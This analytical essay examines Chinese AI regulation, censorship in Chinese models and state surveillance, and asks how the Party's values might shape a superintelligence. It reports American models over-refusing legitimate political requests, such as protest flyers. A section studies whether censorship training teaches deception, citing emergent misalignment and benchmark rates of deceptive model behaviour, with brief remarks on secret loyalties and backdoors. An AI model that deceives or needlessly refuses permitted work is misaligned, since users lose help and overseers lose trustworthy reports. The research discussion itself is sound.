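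Concern for public health does not explain why China ended zero-Covid when it did, in December 2022. It was winter, many of the very old had not had a booster, and the government had never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for general use. The protests may not have been decisive either, since officials had started loosening the rules earlier in November, before the protests, and the virus was already spreading despite the restrictions. Independent estimates mostly put deaths over the next two months between one and two million, compared with an official count of around 80,000. In February 2023 the leadership declared the episode a miracle in human history.

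The Party defended the policy as a matter of principle for nearly three years, yet doctrine did not stop it from abandoning the policy within weeks. But if the Party had coolly followed its own interests, it would have ended the policy earlier and with better preparation. Xi had tied his personal prestige to the policy, which explains the delay about as well as the instinct to preserve power that Shih blamed.

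Judging from only two cases, the doctrine is a fairly good guide to what the leadership will not give up but a poor guide to the policies it will choose. In both cases the leadership changed course under pressure, from a weak economy and, with Covid, from a virus that officials could no longer contain. The Party might be less pragmatic with a superintelligence, which could keep the economy growing through a bad policy or make the policy easier to enforce, so that the pressure might never build up. Officials' cynicism would also offer less protection than it does now, because an AI trained to uphold the Party's slogans may act on ones that officials can repeat at meetings and ignore.

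### Loosening control to keep innovation going

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks the Party usually handles the trade-off between control and growth more cleverly than this. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), she starts from Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma". A ruler who keeps tight control stifles the innovation a modern economy needs, but if he loosens it he may lose power. Many Western observers concluded that China would either stagnate or liberalise.

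Lind argues that China's leaders found a third option, which she calls smart authoritarianism. They invested heavily in education, let scientists and students join research networks abroad, and kept the economy stable enough to attract foreign investors, who brought technology. They tolerated private companies, commercial media and increasingly good universities, all under Party supervision. This limited pluralism spread ideas and helped the Party learn about social problems before they grew. Censors often slow access to unwelcome information or bury it under other material instead of banning it, and the police prefer early, selective pressure to open violence.

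The results are impressive. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France and Germany, and its companies lead the world in commercial drones and electric cars. According to a similar account of censorship in The Ideas Letter, the Party never aimed to block everything, partly because China could not have caught up scientifically without some openness.

Lind's evidence refutes the old claim that autocracies cannot innovate. It does not show that control does little harm to innovation, because nobody can observe how inventive a freer China would have been. Xinjiang is also a very large exception to selective repression, since by some estimates the authorities there detained up to a tenth of the region's non-Han population. Zero-Covid fits the theory badly too. Lind mentions it as a crisis that doubters wrongly expected to endanger the regime, but the regime's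 survival does not show that it acted smartly.

As long as Chinese laboratories depend on human researchers, the Party has a strong reason to let them publish, travel and argue with each other. But it allows this because it needs their work, and its doctrine places no value on free inquiry that might threaten Party rule. If AI did the research, tight control would reduce innovation much less, and the king's dilemma would largely disappear. Smart authoritarianism might therefore last only as long as the Party needs skilled people.

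### Does the Party want to dominate other countries?

In *The long game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, makes the best-known case that China has large ambitions. He starts from the idea that a dominant power keeps other states in line through force, inducements and legitimacy, and that a rising power that wants to replace it without a war first blunts those tools and then builds its own. In Doshi's account, China quietly blunted American power in Asia from 1989 to 2008, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look threatening. From 2008 to 2016, after the financial crisis made America look weaker, China built its own position in the region. Since Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, it has been trying to do both worldwide.

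Doshi relies on a database of Party documents, including memoirs and daily records of senior officials, and gives special weight to the set phrases leaders use to announce agreed policy. He expects China to want a world order by 2049 in which American forces have left Japan and South Korea, neighbouring countries defer to China, and China has "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world. He does not predict that China would govern other countries, but this order would still be more coercive and less liberal than the present one.

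Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They found China's aims to be "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and mainly about its borders, sovereignty, foreign trade and regime stability. Most of these concerns go back to the Qing dynasty, which suggests that China's goals have not grown with its power. They also deny that China exports its ideology, whereas the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* accuses Beijing of writing Party principles into the documents of international institutions. Both could be right, because a government can make the world more favourable to autocracies without trying to convert other countries to communism.

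The obvious objection to relying on official statements is that governments lie. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, a set of letters to the journal that had published the article, wrote that its data show only what China says it wants. The article had already responded that Chinese schools teach children the same peaceful message, so the state must want its own people to believe it. The newsletter Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* adds that teaching a message to 1.4 billion people makes it politically harder to contradict later. The end of zero-Covid suggests that reversing an official message may still be fairly easy. Probably the most damaging objection came from one of the newsletter's readers, who argued that official language would look much the same whether or not China had hidden ambitions, which would make it very weak evidence of China's intentions. Japan, for example,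 called its wartime empire a co-prosperity sphere.

Counting phrases can also mislead. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall warned that searches for "the United States" miss the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2026). In the security white paper, for example, Beijing complains that "a certain major power" has withdrawn from treaties and destabilised the world.

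Denny Roy of the East-West Center, writing in Asia Times, argued from China's conduct that a regime preoccupied with its own survival can still be aggressive abroad. Mao entered the Korean War partly because he feared political pressure from an American ally on his border, and in 2020 China punished Australian exporters after their government asked for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. A state can also become more aggressive without changing its aims if its means of pursuing them grow. Roy accepted that most of China's territorial claims are old, but observed that it now enforces them with artificial islands, patrols and military pressure on Taiwan.

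Sceptics of Chinese ambition also fairly object that people too often treat military power and authoritarian rule as proof of hostile intent (*We want to know what China wants*, Pearls and Irritations). If observers dismiss China's peaceful statements as deceit and its peaceful conduct as biding time, no evidence could show that its aims are limited. Doshi's method raises a similar concern, because someone who searches a huge body of documents for a long-term plan has a good chance of piecing one together whether or not it existed.

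The blogger Arjun Panickssery applied the argument to AI in *China Derangement Syndrome*. He noticed that Americans who call for winning an AI race conflate three fears: that China might overthrow Western governments, win so much prestige that other countries copy its system, or make its own regime impossible to overthrow. He considered the first fear unfounded. By his count, China has one military base abroad against more than 700 American ones, spends 1.7% of its GDP on defence, and has settled most of its land borders by compromise, often taking the smaller share. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and unlike the United States or the Soviet Union, it has little history of crusading overseas for an ideology.

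Some of Panickssery's claims are too strong. He wrote that China had never attacked a country that did not border it, but around 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He captured a king in Sri Lanka and took him to China. He also wrote that China had never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, but in the 1960s Mao's government armed and trained communist rebels in Burma and backed others across Southeast Asia. But Deng wound that support down and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so Panickssery's description is mostly right for the past four decades.

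But this describes a country that had much to lose from aggression. Panickssery raised this problem himself, noting that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, yet within decades Americans were helping to dismantle European empires. The Lowy Institute's *Yes, China does seek hegemony* likewise predicts that China will do what great powers do once it has the means. One of Panickssery's readers said that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world if it could do so while losing almost nothing.

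China's past restraint tells us little about how it would act with a decisive strategic advantage. The Maritime Executive's *Worried About China's Rise?* faults hawks for never explaining how Beijing would get past India, Russia and Japan, three great powers with every reason to resist it. That is a good objection today, but it would fail if China had such an advantage. Still, weak evidence of restraint is not evidence that China wants to conquer other countries. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, although a war would have taken many lives and resources.

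The Party's priorities suggest a course between restraint and world conquest. It protects its own rule more consistently than anything else, and it believes that foreigners threaten that rule. If acting abroad became easy, it would have good reason to stop any other country from building a superintelligence, to take Taiwan, and to silence exiles and foreign critics. It would have much less reason to govern countries such as Brazil or France. This is compatible with the inward-looking regime that Kang and colleagues describe, but it would still leave every other country permanently dependent on Beijing's goodwill.

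## How are the Party's values built into Chinese AI models?

Generative AI in China must uphold the core socialist values, which are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few people would object to these values, but the list is too vague to train a model on. Officials have therefore turned it into types of forbidden content, and then into test questions with pass marks. The resulting system resembles product safety regulation and focuses much more on restricting what a model says than on shaping its goals.

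### From a law to a pass mark

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of the cybersecurity commission that Xi chairs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the CAC's first draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The economy was weak and ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were, so the regulators softened the draft.

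They kept the political prohibitions. Article 4 bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity, according to the translation quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should comply. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators use it to decide which services to register. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

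The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harming the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the other fourteen cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information. Most of these would be unremarkable in an American company's usage policy. The political items differ because they protect the state from criticism, and because one of the eight covers anything else the law prohibits.

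Developers have to apply the list at each stage of building a model.

**Choosing and filtering data.** A company must sample each source, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must then filter everything it keeps. In the suggested check, inspectors read at least 4,000 items by hand and scan at least a tenth of the data with software. To pass, 96% of the items read by hand and 98% of those scanned must be clean. Even under these strict limits, a dataset of a billion documents could contain 20 million that should have been removed. Companies may also use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio. The training data of a large Chinese model therefore almost certainly includes material about the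 events the model is not supposed to discuss.

**Training.** Developers must treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests collecting questions that provoke bad answers, training the model on them and testing it again. It also suggests fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples). At least one auditor must approve every safety example.

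The standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be free of all 31 risks. This applies to content "directly output by the model", before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by putting a good filter on an uncensored model.

Suppose a company wants to register a new chatbot. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks, a second of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 it should answer. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes and thresholds are the standard's minimums.

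| Test | Questions | Threshold | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 90% | 930 safe (93%) | pass |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 | at least 90% | 912 safe (91.2%) | pass |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 300 | at least 95% | 288 refused (96%) | pass |
| Refuses what it should answer | 300 | at most 5% | 21 refused (7%) | fail |

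This chatbot fails because a company must pass every part. It is too cautious, but if the developers make it answer more questions, the 96% in the third row may fall below the threshold. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics. It has to learn which political questions to refuse and how to answer the others acceptably.

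The 90% rule also allows more failures on core-values questions than it appears to. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on the eight core-values risks, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200. A model could fail half of those and still score 90% if it got everything else right. The refusal test makes this less likely, although its thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

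**Registration.** A service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. The CAC counted 238 generative AI services that did so in 2024. It also checks services after release. In a 2025 campaign that Pan and Xu describe, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

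Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ staff to monitor the answers. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A model that runs on a phone must have its own keyword filter and keep logs.

CSET doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. This doubt seems reasonable for copyright or personal data, where violations are hard to see, but it is less convincing for political content, because an official can check a chatbot by asking it a question.

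### Rules for AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies published separate rules for AI that imitates a person, such as a virtual friend or partner. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists their aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and individual rights.

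Much of this is consumer protection. The draft required a human operator to take over when a user talked of suicide, according to a summary by another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026). But it also required companies to train on data that conformed to the core values and to traditional Chinese culture, instead of relying only on output filters. According to Latham & Watkins, Article 8 of the rules bans content that violates the core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

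An AI companion that talks to the same lonely person every night could probably shift his opinions more than a chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The rules don't order companies to indoctrinate anyone, but they do forbid hostile content, so a companion may not disagree with the Party on anything important when a user brings up politics.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

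Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each one 100 times. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

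Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. But the rates for Baichuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the American range, so high inaccuracy was much less widespread among the Chinese models than frequent refusal.

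Chinese models might behave this way only because they learn from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Every model refused less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just less capable or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often of the four Chinese models.

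Pan and Xu warn that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins could explain its openness. Three of the four Chinese models they studied date from 2023, so most of the evidence concerns systems that are now obsolete. Still, Chinese companies face penalties for political answers and their models avoid giving them, so the two are probably connected.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai created a benchmark of how well Chinese models comply with the government's ideological rules. According to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), ByteDance's Doubao-Pro was the best at giving ideologically correct answers. The ranking suggests that companies under the same rules complied to different degrees, though it does not show how often even Doubao-Pro failed.

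### What the model has learned and what a filter removes

A user who gets no answer cannot easily tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the response. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw censorship of single responses, whole conversations and accounts. Censorship of conversations and accounts comes from the service around the model. Their main results come from APIs rather than consumer apps, so they probably reflect the model itself more closely, though a company can filter an API too.

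DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been trained to leave out sensitive facts it could otherwise provide. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two texts on the 99 topics with the most censored articles in its data. On nearly every topic, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the answer did. Some of that difference would appear on any subject, because models tend to repeat a question's words while reasoning about it. But the answers often left out only the sensitive part, whereas a crude keyword filter would normally block the whole reply.

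The downloadable version of R1 supports this, because it avoids many of the same subjects even when it runs on computers that DeepSeek does not control. The avoidance is therefore in the model's weights, but a modest amount of further training could undo much of it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 and released a version that discussed those subjects.

Training data can also affect a model in a way that is harder to notice. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2, an American model whose original training data included very little Chinese state media, and gave it extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state. Nobody had trained the model to refuse anything, but after only 6,400 news items it gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, it described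 China as democratic when the researchers asked whether the country was an autocracy.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a topic, while training it on a lot of official news can change what it treats as fact. The second effect would be more useful to a state that wanted an AI to reflect its worldview. It would probably also be harder to remove, because testers would have no refusals to show them which topics were affected.

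### American models have some of the same slant

Chinese propaganda also reaches American models. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, estimates that state-coordinated media make up 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

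The researchers could not repeat the Llama experiment on closed models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Fortune). If language had no effect, the figure should be about 50%. These are old models, and a more favourable answer is not necessarily a false one. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used software that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised text from other text, and also found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

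American models also refuse some political requests. Osmonbekov describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models, nearly all American, to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. The researchers made the requests from Australia, where such a flyer is legal.

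These refusals are hard to defend, but they differ from what Pan and Xu found. The American models Pan and Xu tested answered nearly every factual question about Chinese politics, whereas the Board asked models to produce protest material. Two models in the Board's test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of these political requests. An American company is free to fix the problem, and researchers can embarrass it until it does, but a Chinese company that made the same change to a public chatbot would be breaking the law.

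The slant is harder to fix than the refusals because it comes from the Chinese text available for training. Through that text, the Party already has some influence over models it does not regulate, though there is no evidence that it planned this.

### Does censorship teach a model to deceive?

Some people who worry about losing control of AI think a model trained to conceal information about Tiananmen may learn to conceal other things. If it later acquired its own goals, this habit would help it hide them from its developers.

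The mechanism is plausible. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the model also became deceptive and hostile in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the behaviour looked like a betrayal of the user.

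If that applies to censorship, the form of the censorship matters. A model that declines to discuss a subject is not lying, and nobody calls it deception when American models decline to explain how to make nerve gas. A model in Pan and Xu's study called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. That would be a lie if the model could have identified him correctly, but it may have lacked the information. R1's omissions fall between refusing and lying, because they mislead the reader even though R1's reasoning contains a more accurate account. Training a model to mislead in this way seems more likely to affect its other behaviour than training it to refuse.

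The direct way to test whether censorship affects a model's honesty on unrelated tasks would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with censorship, and compare them. The available benchmarks compare finished models from different companies, which also differ in size, safety training and much else. The best support for such an effect comes from *DecepEval* (2026), which measured how often models deceived under neutral conditions and when the set-up encouraged deception.

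| Model | Tool use: neutral / induced | Coding: neutral / induced | Long tasks: neutral / induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% / 80.6% | 4.3% / 21.9% | 21.7% / 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% / 78.4% | 7.2% / 43.5% | 50.5% / 98.5% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% / 27.1% | 2.2% / 10.7% | 33.1% / 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% / 36.8% | 1.6% / 31.7% | 1.5% / 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% / 45.5% | 11.1% / 27.3% | 5.5% / 84.7% |

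On long tasks that did not encourage deception, the three Chinese models deceived far more often than the two from OpenAI. When the models used tools, though, only DeepSeek's deceived unusually often. Z.ai's GLM deceived less than either OpenAI model when the set-up encouraged deception in tool use or coding. DeepSeek and Z.ai must censor their models under the same content rules, so censorship cannot explain the difference between them.

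Other tests produce different rankings. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game played by several AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 90% of its 49 runs, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. The gap between the two OpenAI models was much larger than the gap between Sol and GLM-5.2, and the latter was too small to be statistically reliable. Sol had the lowest rates of the five models in most columns of the table, so a model that is fairly honest with tools may still deceive often in a game.

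*AgentDecept* (2026) tested tool-using agents under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception, GLM 5.3 FlashX deceived in about 14% of cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra rarely did. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured active and passive deception separately in software engineering. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest rate of active deception, at 91%, and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rate of passive deception, at 99%. GPT-5.5's rates were 2.5% for active deception and 44% for passive deception.

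In the last of these tests, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an automated monitor flagged 52 to 64% of DeepSeek-R1's responses as deceptive, compared with 8 to 15% for a model labelled OSS, apparently OpenAI's open-weight release. The rate was much lower for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash than for R1, even though DeepSeek still has to censor its models.

In these benchmarks, deception depends heavily on the task and the individual model, and Chinese models do not stand out as a group. The benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect of censorship, since so many other things vary. They also mostly measure how often a model deceives, rather than how well it could do so without getting caught, which would also matter in a superintelligence. An inexpensive next step would be to run the same tests on the original R1 and on Perplexity's uncensored version, to see whether removing censorship makes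 a model more honest in general.

### From chatbots to superintelligence

Chinese content control shows that the state can turn a political demand into something engineers can measure, and can get competing companies to meet it. If the leadership ever wrote requirements for the aims of a much more powerful system, it would already have the committees, auditors and registration process in place. The standard also calls for developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. This is relevant to the risk that someone might give an AI a secret loyalty, though no existing method is guaranteed to find one.

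The standard reveals much less about what such a system would want. A model can pass all the tests with almost any goals, or none, as long as it recognises which answers are acceptable. The standard doesn't check whether the model cares about equality or friendship, or whether it would act on those values if it controlled something important.

The standard also applies only to services that companies offer to the public, so it might never cover a superintelligence used inside a laboratory or a ministry. The leadership might want frank answers from that system. If the same model had to give officials the true harvest figures and citizens the approved ones, its developers would need to train it to answer differently according to the user's rank, which would be closer to training in deception than anything in the present rules.

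Present methods seem better suited to making an AI follow the Party's current line than to giving it fixed beliefs. The recommended keyword library changes every week and the test questions every month, and what counts as harming the national image depends on the leadership's recent decisions. Developers who train a model to meet these changing requirements are training it to defer to whoever updates them.

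The present level of reliability would also not be enough. A company can tolerate a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer one time in ten, because it can filter the answer or delete the conversation. An AI that could act on its own across a government's computer systems would need to fail far less often, and its controllers might not be able to undo the failures.

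## How has the Chinese state used AI, and has it strengthened the regime?

Chinese police, censors, prosecutors and prison officers have used AI on the public for about a decade. Their record is the best evidence on whether AI helps the Party keep power, although most of it concerns cameras, databases and simple prediction software rather than systems like the latest language models.

### Cameras and city brains

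During the 2010s Chinese police began to combine facial-recognition cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases. Recognising a face soon became easier than acting on a match. To act, an officer has to know who the person is, whether they are wanted and which patrol is closest, and different departments hold that information.

Many cities have built a "city brain" to combine their data. The most detailed recent account is *The party's AI* (2025) by Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which draws on tenders, company filings, job adverts and state media. The city brain in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls and the number of people in parks. Press reports in 2021 linked it to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one town in the district invited bids for software that would monitor crowds in real time and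 raise alarms, which the town could pass to the district. The same tender covered illegal parking and street vendors, so the town could use the software both for routine street enforcement and to detect protests.

City brains also support predictive policing, which uses past data to guess where trouble will occur or who will cause it. Pudong's earlier "Public Security Brain" was supposed to shift police work from responding to emergencies to managing risks. The Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its city brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar moves that year.

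Tenders show only what officials wanted to buy, and a police newspaper has good reason to print successes. Some of the claims are also less impressive than they sound. Pudong's Public Security Brain had more than 700,000 "neurons", but the word seems to cover any kind of sensor, including smoke detectors. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese sources themselves suggest the Party thinks much work remains, especially in combining data across departments and localities.

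### Choosing whom to detain in Xinjiang

The gravest documented use of such software is in Xinjiang, where police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to select Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim people for investigation and detention. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the platform's phone app, which prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door. Leaked police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year show that the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps they called education and training centres, and formally arrested 706.

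The IJOP software was less advanced than its reputation. Human Rights Watch found that many of its rules were simple conditions, such as whether a driver was the car's registered owner, and that officials collected much of the data by hand, often on visits to people's homes. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions also misidentified people or wrongly classed them as high risk, yet police had orders to follow the platform without question. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five systems from other countries, some of them democracies, and lists staff ignoring required human checks among the features that make abuse possible. In Xinjiang, senior officials appear to have ordered their staff to skip these checks.

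In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. It relied on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, and it treated surveillance in the region as part of the same pattern of abuse. China rejected the findings.

The leadership decided on the campaign. The software did not cause it, but gave the authorities a quick way to pick names from a population of more than twenty million. Its errors did little to slow the detentions, because the authorities were willing to lock up thousands of people who had done nothing illegal, and so needed accuracy much less than a regime that cared about the innocent would.

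### Censorship and opinion monitoring

AI now carries out much of China's online censorship. On a typical platform, software scans each post, image or video and estimates the probability that it breaks a rule. It then blocks the item, slows its spread or passes it to a human reviewer, and repeat offenders accumulate risk scores. Tencent's system can also check nicknames and group messages in workplace chats. Because the law requires every company to censor its own users, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell these tools to smaller firms.

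Since March 2022, the rules have also required platforms' recommendation algorithms to spread "positive energy", which in practice usually means praise for Party policy and national achievements. The leadership seems pleased with the results. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Politburo embraced AI as a tool at a November 2025 study session on internet governance.

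Human censors are still necessary. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job adverts for censors and found that companies needed people to interpret satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what counts as sensitive. Software also handled Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. Those languages offer companies little profit, so the state is paying for models that it openly says are for monitoring them.

This evidence shows that the state has made censorship much cheaper per post, which matters when citizens write billions of messages a day. It does not measure whether censorship changed anyone's opinion or prevented a protest.

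### Courts and prisons

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every Chinese court to develop an AI system by 2025, but said that AI would only assist and never decide a case. The company iFlyTek built the best-documented system, Shanghai's 206 System, which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It assesses how dangerous a suspect is and advises on arrest. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not how the system had reached it or how accurate it was.

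A newer model in Shanghai also checks the prosecutors. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. A busy prosecutor will often find it easier to agree with the model, even though the Supreme Court says AI should play a supporting role.

AI could make Chinese courts more uniform and more obedient to the central authorities. Local prosecutors sometimes use their discretion to show mercy or to do favours for friends, and a model that records every deviation makes both harder. AI can hardly make the courts much harsher on defendants, since by official figures they acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

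State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. One in Guangzhou used facial recognition at roll call to flag inmates who looked angry, then sent them a psychologist. Fujian's prison authority says it is using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates and predict their behaviour. Scientists have found little evidence that software can reliably read emotions from faces, so some of these prisons may be punishing people for their expressions.

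### There is no single social credit score

Western accounts often say the state also uses a score that rates every Chinese citizen. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, described plans for a nationwide system that would "assess the conduct of every person in the country", and Sania and colleagues still cite social credit as an AI system for scoring behaviour.

China's "social credit" is a group of loosely connected policies, most of which concern companies' compliance with regulations. There is no national score for citizens. Courts keep a blacklist of people who have disobeyed judgments, usually by not paying debts, and bar them from flights and fast trains. Some cities, most famously Rongcheng in Shandong, have experimented with points for residents, but many of these schemes were voluntary and offered minor rewards. In 2021 the central government began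 to limit what local officials could record and punish. Sesame Credit, which journalists often confused with the state's system, is a commercial score from Ant Group.

The social credit blacklist can still hurt critics. The journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because of a defamation case he had lost. But checking names against a list requires hardly any AI, so social credit is poor evidence of what AI does for the regime.

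### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

It is hard to tell whether police AI reduces unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison between places might suggest that AI causes protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather to get around this problem.

"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. It compares prefectures, which are administrative areas ranking between a province and a county.

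Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. An estimate that used only unrest linked to the weather was about 0.38, but it varied with how the software randomly split the data, and the median across 100 random splits was 0.24.

To test whether the AI worked, the researchers first estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would lead one to expect. Software chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. Thunder, for example, mattered mainly on days when people were already protesting somewhere else. The researchers then asked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. If *W* is the unrest expected from the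 weather and *A* is the police's accumulated AI, both in standard deviations from the average, their main result is roughly:

Unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A*

In a prefecture with average police AI, each extra unit of expected unrest came with 0.92 units of actual unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the figure was 0.69, a quarter lower. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect.

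Police use of facial-recognition AI probably reduced unrest, since the same technology made no clear difference when other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought it. If the explanation were that well-run cities buy more technology and also have fewer protests, those purchases should also have coincided with less unrest.

The result still deserves some caution. It is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest analysis, but reaches the usual 5% level once the researchers account for differences in population. The unrest data come from news reports, and news coverage of Chinese unrest is bound to be patchy, though the researchers checked their counts against other sources. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, but the researchers found similar patterns in each category. They also say that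 AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability.

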